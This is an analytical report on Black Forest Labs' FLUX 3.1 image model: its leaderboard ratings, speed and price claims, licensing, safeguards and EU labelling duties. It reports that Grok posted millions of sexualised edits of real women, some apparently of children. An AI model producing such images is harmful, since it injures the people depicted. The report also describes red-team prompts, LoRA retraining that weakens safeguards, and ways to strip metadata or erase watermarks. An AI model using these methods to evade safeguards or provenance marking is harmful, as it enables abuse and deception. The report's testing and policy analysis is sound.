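| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1,265 (3) | 1,020 (28) | −245 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,255 (4) | 1,124 (6) | −131 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | 1,230 (5) | 993 (48) | −237 |

HiDream's model went from a tie with GPT Image 1.5 to 85 points behind it. New competitors can't explain that change, since both models were already on the board. The firm that runs the board may have changed the prompts, the voters or the calculation between the two dates. The two models that fell furthest had also both joined the board in the month before the June copy. If early ratings tend to be unreliable, that is a reason for caution about FLUX 3.1, whose ratings were also new at launch.

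Arena also changed its method on 26 October, when its image leaderboards began including votes from sessions in which an AI agent carries out the user's request (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Users in those sessions may want different pictures than people who type a single prompt.

### What votes miss

A preference vote measures which picture people like better, which isn't enough for many jobs. The Image Arena includes prompts that test knowledge and gives evaluators hints to pay attention to it, but evaluators can't check the pulmonary artery's label on a diagram of the human heart if they don't know where the artery is. They may well prefer an attractive diagram with a wrong label to a plain one that is correct.

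Votes are also a poor measure of how often a model fails badly. Suppose a shop uses two models to make pictures of 100 shirts. Model A spoils five of them, for instance by adding a third sleeve, and model B spoils none. Voters choose B in those five cases but prefer A's lighting in 60 of the other 95. A therefore wins 60% of the votes, which puts it 70 points ahead. If the shop chose A for a catalogue of 10,000 shirts, it would have to find and replace about 500 spoiled pictures, and would probably have been happier with B.

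Voters also tend to miss small changes outside the edited area, even though the editing board shows them the source picture. The firm tests at about 1 MP, so the ratings don't cover FLUX 3.1's 4K pictures, where errors in fine texture would be easier to see.

Professionals may also want different things from a picture than a general panel does. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a blind test from August by Everypixel, which offers several image models through its own app. Thirteen professionals compared two pictures at a time, making 863 choices across 48 commercial scenes. Some pictures were real photographs, and the others came from FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, Qwen Image 2 and GPT Image 2. The test predates FLUX 3.1.

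GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall, but there was no clear winner when the professionals compared the two directly. On photographic plausibility, they preferred the real photographs 51.7% of the time. These results are consistent because the overall ranking also depends on how each did against the other two models. The direct comparison was also small. If the judgments were spread evenly over the six possible pairs, each pair had about 144, giving a margin of error of roughly ±8 percentage points.

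Everypixel concludes that the best models are now good enough that the choice depends on the job. Rebules recommends GPT Image 2 for polished commercial pictures with a detailed brief, Qwen Image 2 for controlled editing, and FLUX.2 [klein] for trying out many rough ideas quickly. On the Image Arena's generation board, GPT Image 2 would beat FLUX.2 [klein] 9B in about 79% of votes, so someone choosing by rating alone would never consider the smaller model. Everypixel sells access to many models and benefits if customers use several, but its reasoning is sound and applies to FLUX 3.1, which BFL sells mainly for jobs where speed and volume matter.

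### How companies can influence a ranking

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers from Cohere and several universities, criticised Arena's ranking of chatbots. It reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and counted 27 such versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. It also argued that these companies received far more of the voting data, which they could use to train models to do well on the leaderboard. Arena's operators disputed some of the figures and defended pre-release testing as a way to find out which version people prefer.

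Choosing the best of several private results inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. With ten versions, each with an independent margin of ±9 points, the luckiest would on average score about 7 points too high. That is more than the six points that separated eighth place from twelfth on the Image Arena's generation board in early autumn. Votes cast after the release gradually remove this bias, unless the operator keeps giving weight to the lucky early ones.

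Image models are also tested before release. BFL's launch post included charts with Artificial Analysis ratings, so evaluators must have voted on FLUX 3.1's images before the public could use it. Buyers therefore had a rating on the first day. It isn't known whether BFL tested other versions in the same way.

Changing the prompts every month makes it harder to train a model to suit the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis says that a rotating prompt set "cannot be overfit", which is true of memorising particular prompts. But developers can still train for the panel's tastes, which don't change with the prompts. If evaluators tend to favour warm light or strong contrast, a developer can train a model to produce more of both and gain points on every new set of prompts. The firm also says that it accepts no payment for listings or favourable results.

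## Testing the claim to be the fastest frontier image model

FLUX 3.1's ratings put it among the better image models but not at the top, so its main selling point is speed. BFL's speed claim is best supported for generating images at about 1 MP, is less well supported for editing, and may be wrong at 4K.

### BFL's times and headlines

Black Forest Labs published times for both modes and both tasks at its three standard sizes. The table shows the smallest and largest, and the 2K times lie between them. For 16 MP, the company gives a range of 13.0 to 20.5 seconds. The low end is presumably fast generation and the high end quality-mode editing, as at 1 MP. The 19.1-second figure for fast-mode editing comes from launch reports.

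| Task | Mode | 1K (1 MP) | 4K (16 MP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Fast | 2.7 s | 13.0 s | 4.8 times |
| Generating | Quality | 3.2 s | Not established | |
| Editing | Fast | 4.0 s | 19.1 s | 4.8 times |
| Editing | Quality | 4.5 s | 20.5 s | 4.6 times |

The first headline in the launch post is "Generate and edit images in 3 seconds." Generation times in both modes do round to three seconds, but editing takes a third to a half longer.

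The second headline claim is that the model "generates" 16 MP images "in under 15 seconds". Fast mode takes about 13 seconds. Quality mode probably meets the claim too. It seems to add 1.4 seconds to a 16 MP edit, and if it adds the same to generation, an image takes about 14.4 seconds. The claim doesn't cover editing, which takes at least 19 seconds at 16 MP.

Some coverage missed this distinction. AlternativeTo's *FLUX 3.1 Image adds 3-second generation and mask editing* (2026) gives three seconds for both generation and editing, and under 15 seconds for 16 MP output in general. Faisal pointed out that the range makes the 4K claim "softer than the headline suggests", but attributed the range to an unnamed report when BFL's own chart shows it.

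BFL also says the speed "feels real-time". In fast mode, the ten successive edits of the villa in its demonstration would take about 40 seconds of waiting at 1 MP and 191 seconds at 16 MP. A designer could reasonably call the speed at 1 MP close to real time, but not the speed at 16 MP.

### How the wait grows with size

Fast generation at 4K takes only 4.8 times as long as at 1K, although it produces about 16 times as many pixels. This is surprising because the transformer's work should grow at least 16-fold. Stronger compression or sparse attention alone can't explain the difference, since neither can reduce that growth below 16-fold. BFL hasn't explained the figures, so what follows is inference.

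The simplest explanation is that much of the wait at 1 MP has nothing to do with the size of the picture. Suppose the wait consists of a fixed part F and a part V that grows in proportion to the number of pixels:

F + V = 2.7
F + 16V = 13.0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 15V = 10.3, so V is about 0.7 seconds and F about 2.0 seconds. If attention makes V grow faster than the pixel count, V must be even smaller at 1 MP. If it grew 50-fold, V would be 0.2 seconds and F 2.5 seconds. So if BFL uses the same hardware and the same number of steps for every size, about three quarters or more of the three-second wait is overhead, such as queueing, network time and processing the prompt. This is plausible because the distilled version of Klein needs 0.55 seconds of computing for a 1 MP picture on a very fast chip.

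BFL may also give large pictures more GPUs, which would shorten the wait at 4K and raise its costs. A 1 MP picture may be too small to keep a large GPU fully busy, so that the chip processes bigger pictures more efficiently. Or the system could run fewer steps at high resolution, or generate a smaller picture and enlarge it. Enlarging seems less likely, because BFL advertises "native" 4K generation for FLUX 3 Image and Klein, and "native" normally means that the model generates the picture at full size.

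Editing is also faster than a simple calculation suggests. A source picture of the same size doubles the number of image tokens, so the size-dependent part of the wait should at least double. At 16 MP that part is about 11 seconds for generation, so an edit should take at least 24 seconds, but it takes 19.1. BFL may shrink the source picture first, or compute the source's keys and values once and reuse them at every step. It has probably reused keys and values before, because Black Forest Labs' *Overview*, a price list from before FLUX 3.1, mentions a service called "flux-2-klein-9b-kv", and "KV" is the usual abbreviation for stored keys and values.

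The 16 MP figures are further evidence that quality mode doesn't simply run more steps on the same hardware. If it did, the half second it adds at 1 MP should grow to at least eight seconds at 16 MP, but it seems to grow to only 1.4 seconds.

### Who holds the stopwatch

Artificial Analysis times image services as well as rating them. Every two hours, at a random moment, its software asks each service for one picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using a new prompt each time so that the service can't return a stored picture. It measures the time until the finished picture has downloaded, because some services return a web address before the picture is complete. The firm reports the median of the past three days, usually about 36 measurements.

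Ordinary customers may wait a little longer than these figures indicate. The firm switches off safety checks and watermarks where a service allows it. Its timings also exclude logging in, retries after a failure, and any time a service spends loading the model. Some services require customers to check repeatedly whether the picture is ready, and the software does so every tenth of a second. An app that checks once a second would detect a finished picture half a second late on average, adding almost a fifth to a wait of 2.7 seconds.

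The median also doesn't show how long the slower requests take. If 60 of 100 pictures took 2.7 seconds and the other 40 took ten, the median would still be 2.7 seconds. The firm calculates the 95th percentile too, the time within which 95% of requests finish, which is often more useful for an app whose customers are impatient.

These timing tests cover only generation from text, at about 1 MP. BFL's charts use Artificial Analysis' ratings on one axis, which may suggest that Artificial Analysis also measured the times on the other. Its published method doesn't include timing edits or 16 MP images, so those times are presumably BFL's own. The 2.7 and 3.2 seconds for generation could come from either company.

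This matters because BFL timed Klein on its own servers in its October comparison, which slightly favoured Klein. If BFL did the same for FLUX 3.1, a fair comparison would add perhaps a few tenths of a second to BFL's times. Early independent figures are also provisional. Artificial Analysis warns that they reflect initial runs and may change, and queues can be longer or shorter than usual around a launch.

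### Rivals' times

Comparable times for the main rivals are scarce. Some companies publish none, and the rest give round numbers, often without stating the task or image size.

| Model | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3.1 Image, fast | Generating at 1 MP through the API | 2.7 s |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, fast | Editing at 1 MP through the API | 4.0 s |
| Nano Banana 2 | One image, size and task unspecified | 4–6 s |
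| Nano Banana 2 Lite | One image at 1 MP | From 4 s |
| Krea 3 | Editing at 2K (4 MP) | Under 8 s |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Computing time only | Under 1 s |

BFL names Google's Nano Banana 2.1 as the model to beat. According to Blanco (2026), in *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google*, Google released it on 6 October and built it on a newer language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its generation time per image isn't established. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* that its predecessor takes four to six seconds per image, but the new version could be faster or slower.

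Google also has a model designed for speed, Nano Banana 2 Lite, which Google Cloud says can generate an image "in as little as four seconds". That is a best case, but FLUX 3.1's median of 2.7 seconds is still about a second faster, even with a few tenths added for network time.

OpenAI's models lead the quality rankings but seem to be slow. Rebules reports that the professionals in Everypixel's test found GPT Image 2 precise but slower than its competitors, though it doesn't give a time in seconds. The speed of the models OpenAI has released since then hasn't been established, nor has that of Seedream 5.5 from the Chinese company ByteDance.

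Krea, which sells AI tools for designers, says that its Krea 3 model finishes an edit in under eight seconds at 2K. Linear interpolation between BFL's times for 1K and 4K suggests that FLUX 3.1 would take about 7.0 seconds for such an edit in fast mode and 7.7 in quality mode. Krea's figure is only an upper limit, so Krea 3 could be about as fast as FLUX 3.1 at this size or considerably faster.

### What "fastest frontier" includes

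The strictest reasonable definition of "frontier" would include only models that people rate at least as highly as FLUX 3.1. In early autumn, the models around that level or above came from OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta. FLUX 3.1 generates 1 MP images faster than any of them with a known time, but several have no known time, including Meta's Muse Image and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. The Microsoft model is probably the most serious challenger, because its name suggests a version built for speed and its rating was only seven points below Muse Image's. In its chart descriptions, BFL claims only that FLUX 3.1 is faster than every frontier model "shown".

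FLUX 3.1's lead is much less certain for editing at 1 MP. It takes 4.0 seconds in fast mode, which only equals the lower end of Nano Banana 2's range, and half a second longer in quality mode. FLUX 3.1 is ahead if editing is also slower than generating on Nano Banana 2, which is likely, but Google's newer model may be just as fast as FLUX 3.1.

A looser definition of "frontier" includes models that are clearly worse but faster. The University of Florida, which offers BFL's older FLUX.2 [klein] models to its staff and students, says they can compute an image in less than a second. In early autumn, Muse Image would have won about 73% of votes against the better of the two models. Few people would call FLUX.2 [klein] a frontier model today, but a customer who needs quick rough drafts may not care.

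Other companies also speed up models they didn't create. Artificial Analysis listed two accelerated versions of FLUX.2 [dev] from the hosting company Fal. One of them, Turbo, scored only two points below the original, which is within the margin of error, and cost a third less. Someone could do the same with a better open model. Artificial Analysis's rules allow it to label such services "Modified" and hide them from the default view, so a buyer who checks only that view might miss a faster option.

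At 4K, Google's older model, Nano Banana 2, may be faster than FLUX 3.1. DeepLearning.AI's list of the model's features gives sizes up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels but only one range of times, four to six seconds. If that range covers every size, Nano Banana 2 makes a 4K picture in less than half the time FLUX 3.1 needs. If it covers only 1K, Google's billing allows a rough estimate for 4K. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* lists 1,120 output tokens (the units Google charges for) for a 1K image and 2,520 for a 4K image, or 2.25 times as many. If time grew at the same rate, a 4K picture would take 9 to 13.5 seconds, against 13.0 for FLUX 3.1. This is weak evidence, because billing units may have little to do with computing time, but BFL's claim to be the fastest "in the world" is doubtful at 4K until someone times both models at that size.

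Timing the models directly on a GPU would give yet another ranking. BFL's times for FLUX 3.1 all measure a hosted service, so they include BFL's queue and depend on its choice of hardware. Klein takes 0.55 seconds on a GB300, far less than FLUX 3.1's 2.7 seconds, but it takes 4.54 seconds through BFL's API, where FLUX 3.1 is faster. BFL may run FLUX 3.1 on faster hardware, or it may have improved the service since October. In either case, part of FLUX 3.1's speed would come from the service rather than the model.

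Software can make just as large a difference. Modular, which sells software for running AI models, advertises a FLUX.2 test in which generation time fell from 3.73 to 0.51 seconds with identical weights. This is a vendor's figure, and the baseline may have been slow. Still, the same model can clearly run at very different speeds depending on the software, so "fastest frontier image service at 1 MP" would describe BFL's evidence more accurately than "fastest frontier image model in the world".

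### Prices and resolution

FLUX 3.1 costs $0.015 per image in fast mode and $0.030 in quality mode, both at 1 MP. Both prices include input images, so an edit with several references costs the same as a new picture. This can save BFL's existing customers money, since the company's earlier price list charges from $0.03 for a new picture with FLUX.2 [pro] and from $0.045 for an edit.

Including reference images in the price saves very little compared with Google's pricing. Nano Banana 2 uses 1,120 tokens per input image, and MyArchitectAI's *Nano Banana API Pricing (2026)* lists input tokens at $0.50 per million. Each reference therefore costs about a twentieth of a cent, and ten add about half a cent to an image that costs $0.067.

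FLUX 3.1's price above 1 MP isn't established. The words "at 1 MP" suggest that larger pictures cost more, and FLUX.2's prices rise with resolution. The increase could be small or very large, depending on the pricing formula. The table applies four possible formulas to a fast-mode picture.

| If the price grows | Price at 16 MP |
|---|---|
| Like FLUX.2 [klein], by $0.001 per extra megapixel | $0.030 |
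| Like Nano Banana 2, by a factor of 2.25 | $0.034 |
| Like FLUX 3.1's own generation time, by a factor of 4.8 | $0.072 |
| In proportion to the number of pixels | $0.240 |

Nano Banana 2 costs $0.151 at 4K, so FLUX 3.1 would be cheaper under any of these formulas except the last. Blanco gives the price of Nano Banana 2.1 as $0.0336 for a 1K image, half that of Nano Banana 2. If its price rises with size as Nano Banana 2's does, a 4K image costs about $0.076, roughly what FLUX 3.1 would cost if BFL charged in line with its waiting times. BFL's 1 MP price is a poor guide to the cost of a large 4K job, which is better estimated from BFL's price for that size.

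### The cost of 100,000 catalogue images

The table shows what an online shop would pay at list prices for 100,000 product pictures at 1 MP. The figures for models other than FLUX 3.1 and Nano Banana 2.1 come from Artificial Analysis' late September 2026 list, so some may have changed.

| Model | Price per image | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image Turbo (Alibaba) | $0.005 | $500 |
| Muse Image (Meta) | $0.010 | $1,000 |
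| FLUX 3.1 Image, fast | $0.015 | $1,500 |
| MAI-Image-2.6-Flash (Microsoft) | $0.0195 | $1,950 |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, quality | $0.030 | $3,000 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | $0.0336 | $3,360 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | $0.090 | $9,000 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | $0.2107 | $21,070 |

Fast mode costs less than half as much as Nano Banana 2.1 and about a fourteenth as much as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. The list shows Sunburst at its "max" setting, so a lower setting would presumably narrow the gap with OpenAI's model. Quality mode is only 11% cheaper than Nano Banana 2.1, a difference that hardly matters if one of them needs fewer corrections.

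BFL doesn't have the lowest price at its level of quality, though. Muse Image costs a third less than fast mode, and its early-autumn rating was about what FLUX 3.1 would have needed for seventh place. Muse Image is worth testing for a shop that doesn't mind waiting. Z-Image Turbo costs two-thirds less than fast mode, but its rating was far lower.

Faisal reports that BFL's launch discount halves both FLUX 3.1 prices from 3 to 17 December, then takes a quarter off the full prices until the end of the month. The shop would pay $750 in fast mode or $1,500 in quality mode during the first period, and $1,125 or $2,250 during the second.

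Google gives a discount for jobs that can wait. MyArchitectAI lists Nano Banana 2 at $0.034 per 1K image in batch mode, about half the standard price. If Google offers the same discount on Nano Banana 2.1, the catalogue would cost about $1,680, slightly more than in FLUX 3.1's fast mode. BFL's earlier price list has no batch discount, so four images cost four times as much as one.

A catalogue job can wait, so BFL's speed matters less here than its marketing suggests. If the shop edited one photograph after another at 4.0 seconds each, 100,000 edits would take 4.6 days. With 20 requests running at once, the job would take about five and a half hours. A model that needs six seconds per edit would finish in the same time with 30 requests at once. For this shop, the number of simultaneous requests that a provider allows matters more than the wait for each picture. The wait matters more in virtual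 try-on, because a shopper is looking at the screen while the model works.

Checking the pictures may well cost more than generating them in either mode. If an employee who costs $20 an hour spends ten seconds on each picture, checking costs about $5,600. The choice between fast and quality mode therefore depends mainly on labour costs. Quality mode adds $1,500 to the bill, the cost of 75 hours of that employee's time, or 2.7 seconds per picture. It is cheaper overall if its better lettering and detail save more than 2.7 seconds of checking and retouching per picture.

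## Access to the weights, safeguards and labelling

FLUX 3.1's published speeds and prices are for the version BFL runs on its own servers, where it can check every prompt and finished picture. BFL has much less control over a model on someone else's hardware, so most of its safeguards depend on how customers get access.

### Hosted, licensed and open models

With Image Studio and the API, BFL keeps the weights, and can refuse a request, close an account or fix a flaw for everyone at once. Customers have to send their pictures to BFL, though they can restrict API requests to servers in the EU or the US. BFL may also train on what they send. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers FLUX 3, reports that text and images from people's use of its models went into training, subject to an opt-out. A film studio with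 unreleased designs would want to opt out before uploading anything.

A company that wants to keep its pictures in-house can license weights from Black Forest Labs and run them itself. The launch post for FLUX 3.1 advertises licences for "FLUX weights" but doesn't explicitly include FLUX 3.1's. The licences probably do cover them, since the company offers elsewhere to license "any FLUX models".

The third form of access is open weights, which Klein has and FLUX 3.1 doesn't. BFL doesn't appear to have announced an open version of FLUX 3.1. One could still follow, since Klein came out two weeks after FLUX 3 Image, but it might again be a smaller model with lower quality. BFL can't withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded, so if someone finds a serious flaw in Klein, BFL can publish a corrected version, but the old copies will keep working.

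### Licences

BFL released Klein under the FLUX Kommunity License. It also sells commercial licences to businesses that want to host Klein themselves, which suggests that the Kommunity License doesn't cover every commercial use. A retailer that wants to build Klein into its shop may therefore need a paid licence.

The previous generation had a clearer split in licensing terms. According to Black Forest Labs' *Can I run or fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] locally?* (2026), anyone can use the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] commercially for free under the Apache 2.0 licence. The 9-billion-parameter version is free only for non-commercial use.

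An older price list, Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025), gives an idea of what self-hosting can cost. The self-hosting licence was $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each further image. At 500,000 images a month, the fee would be $4,999 before hardware. Klein's API starts at $0.009 per 1 MP image, or $4,500 for 500,000. Unless the licence has become much cheaper since 2025, companies will host Klein mainly for privacy or customisation, not to save money.

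Business licences also restrict how the models can be used. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) are part of the company's general terms for developers, which its *Usage Policy* (2026) supplements. The policy bans realistic sexual, degrading or misleading depictions of real people without their documented consent. It also bans political campaigning, military and surveillance uses. These restrictions also apply to modified versions of the models, including any that a retailer has trained further.

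The policy is written to cover everyone who uses any FLUX model. It is doubtful that it covers users of the small FLUX.2 [klein], because that model's Apache 2.0 license doesn't limit what people may use it for.

### Which safeguards survive a download

BFL described its safeguards most fully for FLUX.2, in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The table applies that account to the three forms of access.

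| Safeguard | BFL's servers | Licensed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Works | Works until someone retrains the model | Works until someone retrains the model |
| Training against harmful requests | Works | Further training may weaken it | Further training may weaken it |
| Checks on prompts and pictures | BFL runs them | The company has to run them | Users can leave them out |
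| Signed metadata | BFL adds it | The company has to add it | Users can leave it out |
| Usage rules | BFL can close the account | BFL has a contract with a known company | BFL may never learn who broke them |

BFL filters its training data for pornography, several kinds of nudity and known child sexual abuse material, the last with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The filter has to cover some lawful pictures too, because a model trained on both naked adults and clothed children might be able to combine what it learned from each to produce an illegal picture, even if its training data contained none.

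BFL then trains the model further to suppress certain concepts, for both written prompts and uploaded photographs. The model may respond to a harmful request by ignoring it, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. This behaviour is part of the weights, so downloaded copies have it too. But Klein's base version is designed for further training, including with LoRAs (low-rank adapters), small sets of extra parameters that change what a model draws. A shop can use a LoRA to teach Klein its products, but people could also use LoRAs to teach it what BFL left out.

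On Black Forest Labs' servers, separate software checks the prompt and any uploaded pictures before the model runs, then checks the result. If either check finds a problem, the developer gets a list of reasons, such as violence or sexual content, instead of a picture. Developers can adjust the strictness from 0, the strictest, to a maximum that was 6 for FLUX.1, 5 for FLUX.2 and 4 for FLUX 3 Video. The default was 2 for all three. These figures predate FLUX 3 Image, so FLUX 3.1 may have a different range.

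People who run the weights themselves have to replace these checks. BFL provides filters for its open models, and the licences for its most capable ones require their use. NVIDIA's developer page *FLUX.2-klein-4B* tells users to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. A responsible company will probably do so, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it won't.

### What BFL's safety tests found

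Before releasing five open FLUX.2 models, BFL paid Cinder, a trust-and-safety company, to test whether they could be made to produce sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images of real people. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts. Some were direct requests, while others were disguised with indirect language or an innocent context, or combined harmless parts into a forbidden image. The editing tests included requests to undress a person in a photograph or make them look younger. Human reviewers classified the results.

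Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The safety training cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The small [klein] models, which people are most likely to run at home, did best.

These results are good evidence that the safety training works against people who only write prompts. But BFL published the failure rates relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so the absolute risk is unclear. If Hunyuan failed on half of the 3,800 prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would still have made about 190 forbidden pictures. Follow-up tests with Cinder suggested that standard moderation could remove nearly all the remaining failures. That helps on BFL's servers, but not when someone runs the model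 on their own computer without filters.

The tests also didn't measure how well the safeguards hold up against further training. BFL expects them to be harder to remove than other models' safeguards, but gives no measurements. For open weights, this is the most important gap in the evidence, because one person can retrain a model and share the result with thousands of others. Hosting sites can delete such versions only after someone finds them.

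Less is public about the newer models. Move the Needle reports that Black Forest Labs filtered Klein's data, gave it safety training and had Cinder evaluate both versions, but gives no results. In July, the company promised "rigorous safety-testing" before each release based on FLUX 3. It doesn't appear to have published test results specifically for FLUX 3.1, so the best available guide is the results for FLUX.2, a different model.

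### Misuse of photo editing

Elon Musk's company xAI used FLUX.1 in its Grok chatbot only from August to December 2024, when it switched to its own image model. The controversial FLUX pictures from that period included one of Donald Trump posing with guns, according to Wikipedia's *Flux (text-to-image model)*.

A much more serious case, which didn't involve FLUX, came a year later. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users replied to photographs of women and asked Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X then restricted the feature. xAI hosted Grok and could have blocked these requests from the start, so hosting a model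 doesn't prevent misuse unless the company chooses to block it.

The abilities that BFL sells for legitimate work are also useful for this kind of abuse. Virtual try-on changes a person's clothes while keeping the face and body recognisable, and so does an undressing tool. BFL can't remove that ability without ruining the product, so it has to block particular results. Masks can also make a fake more convincing, because if only the clothes change, the face, room and light in the rest of the picture are real and contain no errors for an investigator to find.

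Faster generation lets attackers make more attempts in the same time. If a harmful request has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. In FLUX 3.1's fast mode, 100 consecutive edits take less than seven minutes and cost $1.50. BFL says it monitors for patterns of abuse and may ban users, but at this speed it would have to respond within minutes.

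Content filters also do little to prevent fraud. Someone could mask the door in a photo of a rental car and ask for a dent. The resulting picture contains no nudity or violence, and a repair shop might have a good reason to request it. A label that identifies the picture as AI-edited is more useful than a filter against fakes like this.

### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

Black Forest Labs labels pictures from its hosted services as AI-generated in their metadata, which is information stored in the image file alongside the picture. The main standard for such labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). To make the metadata trustworthy, the standard uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents and that changes if the picture does.

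The service writes the hash into a record, together with facts such as which tool made the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the record. The hashes will differ if someone has changed the picture, and the signature will be invalid if someone has changed the record.

This makes a C2PA record hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many websites delete metadata when users upload a file. Links to pictures from BFL's API expire after ten minutes, so developers have to store the files themselves, and the record may also disappear if their software resizes a picture before saving it. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a picture is a genuine photograph.

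An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simple version, the software adds +1 or −1 to each pixel's brightness, following a secret list. To check for the watermark, it subtracts the average brightness, multiplies each pixel's value by its number in the list and averages the results. The average is about 1 if the watermark is there and near 0 if it isn't, because the positive and negative values then almost cancel out.

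This works because a picture has so many pixels. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the average for an unmarked 1 MP picture would differ from zero by about 50/√1,048,576, or 0.05. A value of 1 is about 20 times as large and can't reasonably be chance, although nobody would notice a change of one brightness level. Cropping the picture to a sixteenth of its area raises the typical chance error to 0.2, but the software can still detect the watermark as long as it can align the pattern.

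Resizing or rotating a picture puts its watermark out of alignment with the secret pattern used to detect it. Developers design better watermarks to withstand such changes, but running the picture through another image model can still erase them, because the model redraws the fine detail that contains the pattern. Detection usually requires the secret pattern, so the public depends on the company for a checking tool.

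A watermark across the whole picture also conflicts with exact editing, because it changes pixels outside the mask that should match the original. BFL could watermark only the edited area, but a small edit would leave few pixels to hold the watermark.

Pictures from the hosted version of FLUX 3.1 probably carry C2PA metadata, since that is BFL's stated practice, but it's unclear whether they also have an invisible watermark. BFL's Usage Policy forbids removing "C2PA Credentials, digital watermarks" and similar signals, but that doesn't show that every picture has both. BFL's sample code for FLUX.1 adds a simple watermark, but anyone who runs the code can delete that step. For its open FLUX.2 models, BFL links to the C2PA standard and leaves other developers to apply it.

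### What the EU requires on marking

The EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Under an amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May, systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. FLUX 3.1 came out on 3 December, so the duty applied to it from release.

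Signed metadata alone may not be enough, because it is easy to lose. The first draft of the European Commission's voluntary code on marking, from December 2025, called for combining metadata with an invisible watermark. If BFL uses only metadata, it could struggle to argue that its marking is robust.

The law exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's picture. Correcting the brightness of a product photograph would presumably qualify, but putting a different jacket on a real person probably wouldn't. BFL can't know in advance which kind of edit a customer will request, so its simplest option is to mark everything.

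The marking duty also applies to open-source systems. A company that builds an app around Klein and offers it under its own name generally becomes the provider of that system and has to mark the pictures itself. Businesses that publish realistic fakes of real people, places or events have a separate duty to disclose that the images are artificial.

The May agreement also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Black Forest Labs already listed this among the prohibited practices for EU customers when it revised its policy in August.

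### What BFL discloses about training data

The AI Act also requires companies to publish a summary of the material they used to train a general-purpose model. *Just in time*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the rule is meant to help rights holders find out where their work was used. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* says open models aren't exempt.

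BFL's summary for FLUX 3 is dated 1 August 2026, one day before enforcement began. According to the summary, the model entered the EU market on 16 July, but the template requires providers to complete the form before market entry. Unless BFL published an earlier version, the summary was about two weeks late.

The summary reports more than a billion images, more than a million hours of video and between 10,000 and a million hours of audio. The data came from public datasets, licensed collections, other private suppliers and BFL's users, and included synthetic pictures made by older FLUX models. BFL states that neither it nor anyone acting for it used crawlers, programs that collect material from websites automatically. The data could still include scraped pictures, because the suppliers may have collected them before BFL bought the data.

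BFL doesn't name its private suppliers, and the only public dataset it names is Egocentric-100K, from the company Build AI. Its only explanation of how it respects rights holders who opt out of AI training is that its suppliers take "a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws," which doesn't let a photographer check whether a supplier honoured an opt-out.

BFL's answers are also not fully consistent. It ticked "no" for other data sources, a category that includes material labelled by people it commissioned, but it mentions human labelling elsewhere in the form. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), a separate disclosure under Californian law, lists data from labelling services and paid contractors. BFL may have counted this material under another heading.

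The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave Black Forest Labs' summary for FLUX 3 a B for transparency and a C for usefulness. It praised the summary for following the template and giving rights holders some useful information, but wanted more detail on the private datasets. The section on data processing, which includes the answer about opt-outs, scored 17% for completeness.

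The summary may also cover much of what went into FLUX 3.1, since it says BFL may fine-tune or distil FLUX 3 and release the results as later models in the same family. But it covers purchases only up to June 2026, so it wouldn't include anything BFL added for the December release.
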